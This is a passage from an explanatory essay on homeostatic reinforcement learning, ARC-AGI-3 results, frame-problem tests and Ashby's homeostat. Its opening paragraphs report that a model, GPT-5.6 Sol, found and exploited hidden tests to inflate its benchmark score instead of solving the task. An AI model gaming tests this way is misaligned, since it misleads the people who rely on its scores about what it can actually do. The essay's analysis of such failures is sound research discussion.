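- If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

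METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

An automatic scorer that checked only the hidden tests would have accepted the highest figure. The specification was at fault here, because the tests stood in for "solve the problem" and the model found other ways to pass them. This is hard to call a failure to cope with an unfamiliar situation, since finding the hidden tests in a strange environment takes some resourcefulness, which the model used to raise its score instead of doing the task. METR's results do not establish why. Training may have taught the model to aim to pass tests, but METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

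### Games without instructions

So far the evidence mostly favours the critics of externally specified objectives, and their best evidence comes from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the collection of games that the foundation designed for the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell, and the game responds with a new picture. Later levels are harder and combine mechanics from earlier ones.

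The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" because language models are trained on text about a very wide range of subjects. Dust on solar panels would not be a novel context for a model trained on a few maintenance guides. Much less of its training data would help it with a game made of unlabelled coloured cells.

The agent's prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest covers the reply format and what carries over between turns, so the agent has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The paper's statement that the agent is never told the objective is therefore true of each game's objective but not of the test as a whole. The agent has an externally specified objective and must form its own subgoals. The benchmark does not test whether an agent can revise the standard by which it judges its goals.

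Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had finished completely. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that each game was finished by some untrained people, not that a typical person could finish them all.

The score depends on how few actions the agent takes as well as on whether it completes each level. If a fairly typical successful human needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent, and one that takes five times as many scores 4 percent and is allowed no further actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total.

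When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. An agent would get about that score by finishing the first level at human speed in one game in thirteen and achieving nothing else. At the time, this would have been good evidence that agents need goals of their own. According to the paper, an agent must decide what to aim for based on its "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues".

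But part of the trouble came from how the models were run. A team at Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a harness (software that sits between a model and its task) that let it run code to look up its earlier moves. The model's score rose from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0 on another game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect from two settings that were not specific to any game. One lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, condenses long conversations. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

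ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9 percent on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which adds OpenAI's own way of preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness.

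The 62.7 percent figure is more useful for the question of internal regulation because it shows what the model does with little help. Astra wrote itself terse notes in a notation it made up as it played. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs refer to coloured mechanisms in the game. Astra was forming subgoals in a game it had to figure out, and the only goal it was given was to win. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

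Compaction is arguably a form of self-regulation, since the conversation's length is part of the agent's own condition and the software acts to keep it within a limit. But it is a very modest form, comparable to the survey robot's rule about parking at 20 percent charge. Nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that Astra came to understand the games by monitoring its own condition, and most of the improvement since March happened without compaction.

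### How far the games resemble an open world

These results are strong evidence that an agent with a given objective can work out what to do somewhere unfamiliar. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it copes badly in the open world. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Everything that matters in the games is in a small grid or the history of moves, whereas the survey robot has no sensor for the dust on its panels.

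The games also change only when the player makes a move, and internal reasoning doesn't affect the score. Dennett's robot R2D1, which ran out of time, would have had as much as it needed. The score tests noticing and finding, the first two of the three things to check, in a small world. It measures the third, cost, only in moves. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

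It is also unclear how novel the games were. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that companies' models had probably absorbed the style of the two earlier ARC benchmarks, because one model used the benchmark's colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them. The foundation keeps the test games for ARC-AGI-3 private and makes them different from the public ones, which reduces the chance that models have trained on similar games. But as the paper acknowledges, a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games, and a high score alone can't show how much of this happened.

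Finally, almost nothing in these games can harm the agent. A wasted move lowers its score, and at worst it loses a level, but it doesn't drain a battery or burn out a motor it will need later. If internal variables help mainly by keeping an agent in working order, then ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of that benefit.

### A written test of the frame problem

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, also tested twelve language models, one of them in two versions, directly on the frame problem. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and lists ten facts, including that a car has broken down in the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late, and mimosa is in flower in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest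 a route. The prompt adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor would also like to take a train to a museum afterwards.

A second prompt concerns the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols a system manipulates get their meaning. The prompt describes an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model has to invent a story about the kluben, say what its emotions would be like, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light.

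The test was zero-shot, meaning that the models saw no worked examples. Each answered each prompt five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria worth ten points each. The average scores out of 60 for some of the models were:

| Model | Library route | Kluben |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
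| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Oka cautiously concludes that certain models are beginning to have substantial answers to both problems. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The high scores are hard to interpret for other reasons.

The grading is not very reliable. One model graded all the answers, including its own, although Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. Oka describes the answers of Phi-3 and a compressed version of it as superficially identical, yet the grader gave them 28 and 19 points on the library task. Oka acknowledges that the scoring needs checking against human judges.

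More seriously, the library prompt removes most of the difficulty. Somebody has already reduced a whole city to ten facts, and the model is told to sort them into relevant and irrelevant. Ten facts are few enough that even R2D1 could have sorted them before the bomb went off. The prompt also contains no map, so nobody can check whether a suggested route is good or even exists. A model can score well by writing what a sensible guide would write. This takes some common sense, which somebody would have had to write by hand into a program from the 1980s. But a test of the wider frame problem would have to make the collapsing building one of a great many details in a task that seemed to be about something else. The kluben prompt is even further from testing what it is meant to test, because it asks for imaginative writing about a word and never connects the word to anything the model can sense.

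### Which failures self-regulation might repair

The CoinRun agent jumping against the wall has two faults. It keeps jumping even though it has made no progress for some time, and it isn't pursuing the coin. An internal variable could help with the first. If each jump used up energy, and the agent took its energy level into account, it would have a reason to stop and try something else. It might then reach the coin by chance, but its energy level wouldn't indicate that the coin was the goal its designers intended.

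Self-regulation may also help with plans that damage the agent. The robot that ruins its motors on steep short cuts does so because its reward leaves out wear. If motor temperature affected how the robot compared routes, that would partly make up for the omission, but only because wear is part of the robot's own condition. If the short cuts also crossed a bed of fossils, the robot could crush them without any change in its internal readings.

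Keys and Chests is an intermediate case. The agent behaves as if it could never have too many keys, and a set point of, say, one spare key would stop the hoarding. But a designer would have to choose that set point, and a designer who knew that the agent would overvalue keys could instead have trained it with more keys.

Self-regulation seems least likely to help in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the hidden tests did not push the model towards any limit. A goal of conserving computation might have favored cheating even more, since copying an answer usually takes less computation than finding one.

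Generating the reward inside the agent would not eliminate goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a CoinRun agent loses energy with every step and is rewarded for the energy it gains by collecting a coin. If the coin is always by the right-hand wall in training, the agent could learn to move right rather than to seek coins, just as the original agent could, because both behaviours lead to the same reward.

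A difference could appear after training. The designers' reward has usually stopped by then, but the agent's energy still falls, and it stays hungry when it reaches the wall without having touched a coin. An agent that is still learning can learn from this that moving right no longer works. One whose policy is fixed may keep jumping until its energy runs out. Even the learning agent only corrects where it looks for food. It learns to reach the coin because the coin feeds it, which would not help designers who wanted it to collect something it could not eat.

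## Rewards computed from the agent's internal state

Under homeostatic reinforcement learning, the survey robot's designers would stop scoring its photographs and instead reward it for anything that brings its battery and motors closer to their set points. An hour in the sun would then earn the robot a large reward when its battery is low and none when the battery is already at its set point. The training algorithm can stay the same because only the source of the reward changes.

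The idea of computing reward from internal state comes from neuroscience. Models of homeostasis described how an animal responds to a deficit, but not how it learns complicated ways to end one, such as remembering where it found food. Models of reinforcement learning described the learning but took the reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) joins the two by defining reward as a reduction in need. Keramati and Gutkin first outlined the theory in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011).

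### From deviations to a reward

Take an agent with N internal variables, whose current values are *h*₁ to *h*_N and whose set points are *h*₁* to *h*_N*. Keramati and Gutkin define its drive as

D = (Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The drive D is zero when every variable is at its set point, and it grows as any variable moves away. The designer picks the exponents *n* and *m*. If both are 2, D is the straight-line distance from the set points. If *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, D is the sum of the squared deviations, which is easier to work with by hand.

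The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

*r*ₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

For the survey robot, measure the battery deficit as the gap between its charge and its set point of 70 percent, so that a charge of 30 percent is a deficit of 0.4. Measure excess heat on a similar scale from 0 to 1. Here is what two actions earn in two conditions:

| Battery deficit | Excess heat | Drive | Charging | Cooling by 0.1 |
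|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.07 (charging by 0.1) | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0925 | 0.0025 (charging to the set point) | 0.05 |

In the first condition, charging by 0.1 reduces the squared battery deficit from 0.16 to 0.09, which earns 0.07. Removing all the excess heat earns only 0.01, so the robot should look for sun. After it has climbed a few slopes with a nearly full battery, cooling earns more than charging, so it should look for shade, even though nobody has sent it a new instruction. This is reprioritising, the lowest grade of goal adaptation, because the designers gave the robot both aims from the start.

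The drive still improves on the rule about parking at 20 percent, because even when the battery is at 45 percent, gaining 0.1 of charge earns a reward of 0.04, which is enough to decide between two otherwise similar routes.

With squared deviations, the robot's reward for cooling doesn't depend on its battery level. Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with *n* > *m* > 1, because one need then suppresses the others, as hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, removing an excess heat of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.01 when the battery is at its set point, but only about 0.0003 when the battery deficit is 0.4. A robot with this drive would concentrate on its most urgent need, but would have little incentive to cool a warming motor whenever its battery was low.

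The drive is also symmetric, so it penalizes going past a set point as much as falling short of it. If the robot charges from 65 to 85 percent, it loses 0.02 in reward. This symmetry makes sense for body temperature but very little sense for a battery. A designer could fix it with an asymmetric function, but that requires knowing one more thing about the robot beforehand.

### Why seeking reward keeps deviations small

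Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent which collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its deviations as small as possible over time. The proof takes three lines. Start with the discounted sum of rewards:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂, and so on. The sum is therefore

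D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its initial drive. If γ is below 1, then 1 − γ is positive, so the agent can raise the total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. The published proof covers paths that end at the set point, where the last drive is zero. The result also holds for a robot that runs indefinitely, provided its drive stays bounded, because discounting reduces the last drive's contribution to zero in the limit.

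The discount factor is essential because, with γ = 1, all the drives except the first and last cancel out of the total reward, so the route between them makes no difference. Suppose the robot starts with a drive of 0.17 and ends the day at 0.01. On a careful day its drive falls to 0.05, then to 0.01, and stays there. On a reckless day it jumps to 0.5, stays there, and drops to 0.01 at the last step. Without discounting, the total reward is 0.16 on both days. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.156 on the careful day and about 0.067 on the reckless one.

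Keramati and Gutkin take this to explain why animals discount future rewards, but the result shows only that discounting is necessary for an agent with this reward. An agent that was penalized for its drive at every step would have a reason to keep deviations small even without discounting.

### Where the guarantee stops

An agent can keep its total deviation small without surviving. The survey robot shuts down at its viability limit of 5 percent charge, where its deficit is 0.65 and its drive is about 0.42. It receives no rewards after that, and the formula gives the same total as if it had kept running forever with a drive of 0.42. The robot would therefore have no reason to prefer staying alive at that level, and it would do better to shut down than to run forever with a drive of 0.5.

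A reward of −D at each step can be worse than one based on the difference in drive, because shutting down ends the penalties and a robot in poor condition gains by dying early. This may partly explain why the difference in drive performed best among the several homeostatic rewards compared in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021).

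The formula also describes the best possible behaviour, but an agent still has to learn that behaviour, and some mistakes made while learning can be fatal. Keramati and Gutkin tried to show that an agent could learn to avoid dangerous states without ever visiting them. Their simulated agent has one internal variable, with a set point of 0 and a starting value of 30, which it can move up or down one unit at a time. At first it chooses at random. A long run of steps in the same direction is unlikely, since ten in a row has a probability of about one in a thousand. After moving the wrong way from a state, the agent is also less likely to do so again when it returns to that state. In a run of a million steps, the agent was never more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61.

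That is reassuring only if the lethal value is well beyond 61, and the simulation doesn't set one. The agents could also undo any step by taking the opposite one, whereas the robot's battery drains whatever the robot does, so random behaviour steadily brings it closer to the limit.

Another weak point is that the reward depends on an estimate. Because food takes time to digest, Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal calculates its reward from taste, which it uses to predict how the food will affect its body. They support this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. Only the animals that could taste the water switched to the yellow key. The theory also explains the appeal of saccharin,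 which tastes as though it will reduce hunger but does not.

The guarantee holds only if such estimates are right on average, and dust can make the survey robot's estimates wrong. If the robot calculates its reward from the charge that an hour of full sun usually brings, parking with dusty panels still earns the full reward, much as saccharin rewards an animal without nourishing it. If it uses the charge that actually arrives, parking earns a third of what it used to. Training would then make parking less attractive, but would not identify what the robot should do instead.

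### Separating the inside from the outside

In the standard formalism, the survey robot's charge is one more entry in the state *s*, alongside the position of the sun and the steepness of the ground. A well-known textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which would include its own battery. Lee and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in three steps:

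1. Split the state into internal states *s*ᴵ and external states *s*ᴱ, each with its own rules for how it changes.
2. Let the two affect each other only through boundary states *s*ᴮ, as air temperature affects body temperature through the skin.
3. Calculate the reward from the internal states, for instance as a change in their distance from a set point.

The condition on the boundary has an exact form:

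*p*(*s*) = *p*(*s*ᴵ | *s*ᴮ) *p*(*s*ᴱ | *s*ᴮ) *p*(*s*ᴮ)

Once the boundary states are known, the internal states carry no further information about the external states, and vice versa. For the survey robot, the current from the solar panels could be a boundary state, because clouds, dust and a low sun affect the battery only by changing that current.

This arrangement doesn't let an agent represent anything new, because a robot that has its charge in *s* and a reward based on that charge is already an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Lee and colleagues hope the arrangement will make learning easier, since internal states keep their meaning when the surroundings change. They offer it as a framework and report no experiments with it.

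The same equation also limits what a robot can learn from its internal variables. If the panel current is the boundary, a robot that already knows the current learns nothing more about the dust from its battery. Dust and thin cloud that reduce the current by the same amount affect the robot's charge equally. The separation that makes internal states dependable also removes the details that would distinguish the two, so the robot would need its outward-facing sensors or its memory of the windstorm.

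The boundary is also hard to draw in practice, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin acknowledge in their review of the field, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Dust stuck to a panel could reasonably count as part of the robot or part of the desert.

### Adding a task

A robot rewarded only for reducing its drive has no incentive to survey a site. Taking photographs uses charge and warms the motors, so the robot would do best to stay where its internal variables change little and move only when they need correcting. The theory suits animals because they have to do a lot to stay alive, but a robot's owners usually want something besides its survival.

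Candia-Rivera therefore combines the two. His agent has a preferred range for each internal variable and pays a homeostatic cost *c*_H for leaving it:

*r* = *r*_task − λ*c*_H

The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each internal variable, weighted by importance. A preferred range suits a battery better than a single set point, and the penalty can be larger for a flat battery than for an overfull one. The parameter λ sets how much weight the agent's internal state has relative to its task.

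Subtracting a homeostatic cost, weighted by λ, from the task reward does not prevent a large enough task reward from outweighing internal damage. Candia-Rivera suggests that the subtraction may ensure that "task success cannot compensate for shattering internal instability", unlike simple reward shaping, which adds extra terms to a reward to guide learning. But if λ is 1, the homeostatic cost is 0.5 and the task reward is 0.8, the net reward is 0.3, and an agent that learns from it will accept the damage for the sake of the task. Raising λ to 2 makes the net reward −0.2, but a task reward of 1.1 makes it positive again.

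The theory of drive reduction has the same problem, which Keramati and Gutkin use to explain overeating. A reviewer for eLife, which published their paper, pointed out that people and many animals do things that are plainly not homeostatic, such as overeating and taking drugs. The paper models overeating by adding a fixed bonus *T* to the reward for very tasty food. If drive is computed from the squared deviation from the set point, and the food changes the internal variable by *K*, the agent behaves exactly as if its set point had moved by *T*/(2*K*). In the simulation, a hungry agent given ordinary food ate until it reached its set point and stayed there. When given tasty food of equal nutritional value, it settled above the set point and ate more in total.

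If the tasty food is replaced with a photograph that gives a bonus of 0.02 and uses 5 percentage points of charge, the formula gives a shift of 0.02/(2 × −0.05), or −0.2. When this robot decides whether to take another photograph, it acts as if its set point were 50 percent instead of 70 percent. A larger bonus would lower the effective set point further, and a large enough one would lower it below the level at which the robot shuts down.

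One of two ways to get the protection that Candia-Rivera wants is to use a cost that grows without bound as a variable approaches its viability limit. For the robot, this could be the negative natural logarithm of its margin above 5 percent charge, expressed as a fraction of the margin at the set point. That cost is about 0.4 at 50 percent charge, 2.6 at 10 percent and 4.2 at 6 percent. It eventually outweighs any given task reward as the charge falls toward 5 percent. But it would not outweigh a reward of 10 until the robot was within a few thousandths of a percentage point of shutting down, so a practical cost would have to rise much more steeply.

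The other way is a hard limit, which rules out any action that the robot predicts would take its charge below, say, 10 percent, however much reward the action would bring. This is closer to what "cannot compensate" means, but it depends on the accuracy of the robot's predictions. A robot could set off across a valley because it predicts that three hours of parking will restore its battery, then find that its dusty panels can't recharge it.

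Candia-Rivera also lets internal variables affect how randomly the agent acts. In his formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's expected value and the "temperature" τ depends on the agent's condition. A low τ makes the agent stick to the action with the highest value, and a high τ makes it try others. He writes that an agent in trouble could lower τ to avoid risks or raise it to search for a way out. In the dust example, lowering τ would keep the robot parked, while raising it might get the robot moving. Both strategies have precedents in biology, and the formula does not determine which to use.

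In his formula, Q depends on the external state and the action but not on the internal variables. Changing τ therefore makes the agent's choices more or less random without changing which action is most likely. To switch from charging to cooling, as the survey robot did earlier, the agent also needs expected values that vary with its battery level and temperature.

### Agents that learned to feed themselves

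The first studies of homeostatic reinforcement learning used small problems, about the size of the survey robot's table of rewards. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) aimed to extend the method to agents with many sensor inputs and continuous control of their movements.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained one such agent, a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints, in a walled area containing ten red and ten blue food balls. The animal senses the distance and direction of nearby balls, the position of its body, and its levels of a "red" and a "blue" nutrient. Twenty times a second, a neural network sets the force at each joint.

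Both nutrients have a set point of 0 and fall by 0.00015 per step. Eating a ball adds 0.1 to the nutrient of its colour. An episode ends if either nutrient leaves the range from −1 to 1, so the animal can die of overeating as well as starvation. Starting from the set point, an animal that ate nothing would starve in about five and a half minutes of simulated time. The reward is 100 times the reduction in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using force.

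The agent gets no reward for walking or for approaching food. It learns to do both because its nutrients run down if it stays still. Walking to a ball is a subgoal in a loose sense, learned from nothing more specific than hunger. The training is not purely homeostatic, however, because it includes penalties for posture and force that the designer added to help the agent learn to walk.

The experiment's real question was whether such an agent eats like an animal over long periods. Biologists study this by giving animals food with the wrong balance of nutrients, so that they must eat too much of one, too little of the other, or both. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of red and blue nutrients, but its only food contains twice as much red as blue. Biologists have described three ways of compromising:

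- **Closest distance.** The animal gets as near as it can to the target overall, and eats 12 units of red and 6 of blue.
- **Equal distance.** It accepts an excess of one nutrient equal to its shortage of the other, and eats about 13.3 of red and 6.7 of blue.
- **No interaction.** It regulates only one nutrient, for example eating until it has 10 of blue and ignoring the 20 of red.

Yoshida and colleagues report that their agents reproduced all three patterns when they changed the simulated metabolism but kept the reward function the same. The equal-distance pattern appears when a surplus of one nutrient makes up for a shortage of the other inside the body. The no-interaction pattern appears when one nutrient always stays at its set point, so the agent has nothing to correct.

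The study usefully shows that a designer can predict long-term behaviour from the internal variables. It is weaker evidence that the agents discovered anything about nutrition. An agent whose reward is based on squared distance would be expected to show the closest-distance pattern, and the researchers obtained the other two patterns by building the corresponding trade-off into the body. They also compared the agents' behaviour with that of animals, and did not design the study to test whether a homeostatic agent feeds itself better than one rewarded directly for eating a balanced diet.

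Comparisons between homeostatic agents are easier to find, though they help with how to build such an agent, not with whether to build one. *Modularity Benefits Reinforcement Learning Agents With Competing Homeostatic Drives* compares a single network that learns from one combined reward with a set of separate learners, each of which handles one internal variable and proposes an action. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues cite related work by Zack Dulberg and others in which separate learners were more efficient in complex environments.

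The review also lists a physical robot and agents that learn from camera images. It describes homeostatic reinforcement learning as a promising basis for autonomous machines, but gives no benchmark scores comparing it with reinforcement learning that uses ordinary rewards.

### A partner that the drive leaves out

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) reports an experiment with clearer controls. Two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. At every step, a high level has a 10 percent chance of becoming low. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses whether to eat it or pass it to the Partner, who can only wait. The episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

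The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.0 at low energy. The researchers trained the Possessor 20 times under each of four conditions:

- When it aimed only at its own homeostasis, it rarely passed food, and episodes did not get longer with training.
- When it could also observe the Partner's energy level, the result was much the same.
- When the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to its own, it passed food often and both agents stayed alive for long periods. It could not see when the Partner was hungry, so it supplied more food than necessary.
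- When it had both the shared drive and the ability to observe the Partner, it passed food selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

The reward explains these results. When the Possessor's energy is high, passing food carries a 10 percent chance of losing about 2.9 in reward, an expected loss of 0.29. It gets nothing in return unless it has the shared drive, in which case feeding a hungry Partner earns it about 1.5. The end of the episode doesn't deter a selfish Possessor either, because ending with high energy yields the same total reward as staying well fed forever.

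Although this world is very small, the same limit applies to any homeostatic agent. If the drive does not include a need, information about that need does not change what the agent is trying to do, so a better camera alone would not stop the survey robot from crushing fossils.

### When conditions change after training

An agent's internal variables keep changing after training, when the designers' reward has usually stopped. Yoshida (2025) suggests that a homeostatic agent with a memory could therefore learn to adapt without further changes to its network, by tracking how each action affected its internal state. The proposed test is a choice between options whose payoffs change over time. Because these changes are part of the task, an agent that coped with them would be handling a kind of change its designer had planned for.

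*Need is All You Need* (2022) deals with concept shift, in which the correct answer for a given input changes after training, as when the users of a recommender system develop new tastes. Its agent is a network that classifies images such as handwritten digits. The digits raise or lower the network's own learning rate, so it has to recognise them correctly to keep that rate within limits. The paper reports that these homeostatic networks adapt to concept shift.

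When the labels change, the network starts making mistakes. Plausibly, these mistakes disturb its learning rate, and a higher rate lets it replace what it had learned. The important comparison is therefore with a network without homeostasis that simply learns faster after an error. If that network did equally well, the benefit would come from the adjustable learning rate and would not require homeostasis.

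Concept shift also leaves out much of what makes the dust difficult. The network still receives the same kind of images and chooses from the same set of answers, and in the online learning the paper describes, correct labels keep arriving. The survey robot has to find an action it has never needed before, without labels and while its battery runs down. None of these experiments put an agent in that position. The nearest equivalent for the four-legged animal would be to coat the food balls with something that blocks digestion, leave the animal's sensors unchanged, and see whether it learned to rub the coating off against a wall before it starved.

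## Reorganising behaviour when internal variables leave their limits

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the survey robot's battery charge affects the reward for everything the robot does. An older design uses the charge only to determine when to change the robot's controller, which turns sensor readings into movements. The controller stays the same while the charge is within its limits. When the charge leaves those limits, the controller keeps changing until the charge recovers.

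This design seems to suit a problem like the dust, because the robot needs only a sign that its present behaviour has stopped working and enough time to find another. It doesn't have to identify why its charge is falling.

### Ashby's homeostat

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) takes the example of a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or dab at them with a paw. With experience, it settles at a distance where it is warm but doesn't get burned. Ashby wanted to know what kind of machine would change its behaviour for the better, when most changes to a complicated machine make it worse.

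His answer combines two feedback loops:

1. A fast loop runs through the animal and its surroundings. The kitten moves, its skin warms or cools, and the change in temperature affects its next movement.
2. A slower loop acts only when an essential variable, such as skin temperature, reaches a limit. It then changes the parameters of the fast loop at random. Warmth might now make the kitten back away, where before it made the kitten approach.

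If the new parameters also take the variable to its limit, they change again. Once a set of parameters keeps the variable within its limits, nothing triggers another change, so the kitten keeps that set. Ashby calls such a system "ultrastable". No part of it has to recognise good parameters, because the system changes its parameters whenever the variable reaches a limit.

An autopilot with ordinary feedback levels the plane after each roll, but if a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed a limit, it would try other parameters, and with luck it would find some that levelled the plane.

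Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test this reasoning. It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three, which pushes their magnets. Depending on the direction and strength of each connection, the magnets either return to the centre after a nudge or swing further and further out.

When a magnet reaches about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a switch moves to the next of 25 positions. Each position holds connection values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within that limit. With one switch in each of its four units, the machine has 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

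In the simplest experiment, a single unit fed its current back to itself. Ashby reversed the connection so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The first new switch position happened to correct this. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. In another experiment, he reversed one unit's effect on a second, and the machine compensated by reversing the second unit's effect on the first.

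He also tried complications that he had not thought of until the machine was finished. In one, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached values that made it stable with the fibre in place. When he took the fibre away, the system became unstable again.

The glass fibre was a mildly novel context, since Ashby had not designed the homeostat to handle it. The machine coped without representing fibres or what had gone wrong. But it had two advantages that a robot in a desert lacks. The trouble showed up within seconds as a swinging magnet, and workable values were common enough for the switches to reach them after a few tries.

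### What the alarm misses

Ashby openly acknowledged the homeostat's failures and counted several of them in its favour, because he wanted to copy the living brain and animals fail in similar ways.

An alarm helps only if it responds to the actual danger. Animals spit out strychnine because it tastes bitter, but they have no defence against a tasteless poison. Ashby also describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, so nothing prompted her to move when her body was in danger. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove.

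The method also fails when harm comes without warning. Ashby imagines a homeostat that releases a powerful spring if it passes through one particular state. It would not avoid that state, because none of its variables would approach a limit until the spring had gone off. A cliff edge would pose much the same problem for the survey robot, because its battery might be full and its motors cool until it drove over.

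Timing is another difficulty, because the homeostat has to keep each new set of values long enough to find out whether it works, and a bad set can do damage in the meantime. Two or three seconds is enough for a magnet, but the survey robot might have to park for most of a day to find out whether a new position charges its battery better.

The homeostat also usually loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another, so it has to start again from nothing when the first environment returns. Animals, by contrast, can switch goals without overwriting what they already know, as Lee and colleagues point out.

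Ashby found that a homeostat could sometimes handle two environments if he alternated between them. Its values kept changing until it reached a set that worked in both. But this becomes impractical as the number of environments grows. If a random set of values has a one in ten chance of working in any given environment, and finding a set that works in one environment takes a second on average, then finding one that works in three takes 100 seconds, and finding one that works in twenty takes about 320 billion years.

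### How long a random search takes

The same explosion occurs in a single environment if the system has many parts that all have to be right together. Ashby's calculation supposes that each of N parts has a probability *p* of becoming stable in any second, independently of the others. For a thousand parts and a probability of one half, the average waiting times are:

| How the parts can succeed | Average time | With N = 1,000 and *p* = ½ |
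|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | (1/*p*)ᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | N/*p* | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Separately, all searching at once | roughly 1/*p* | a few seconds |

Ashby's book gives about eight minutes for the middle case and half a second for the last, but these figures don't follow from his formulas. His formula for the last case is also only a rough guide, because each part takes two seconds on average but the slowest of a thousand takes about eleven. Neither problem affects his conclusion that a task can be impossible if every part must succeed at once but easy if the parts can succeed separately.

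Suppose the survey robot parks using five settings, such as the slope it chooses and the direction it faces. Each setting has ten possible values, and only one combination clears the dust. If the robot tries one random combination per day, it will need 100,000 days on average, or about 274 years. If it could get each setting right separately, it would need about 50 days.

To do that, it would need some sign that one setting was right while the other four were still wrong. Battery charge gives no such sign if it recovers only when all five are right. Ashby's faster searches therefore need both a problem that divides into parts and a signal of success or failure for each part, which a single internal variable can't always provide.

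Complete separation also has a drawback, because the parts can't learn from one another. Ashby cites an experiment in which a sea anemone received pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on the same side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, it took only the meat. When the experimenter began placing the food on the other side, the anemone accepted the paper again and had to learn from the beginning.

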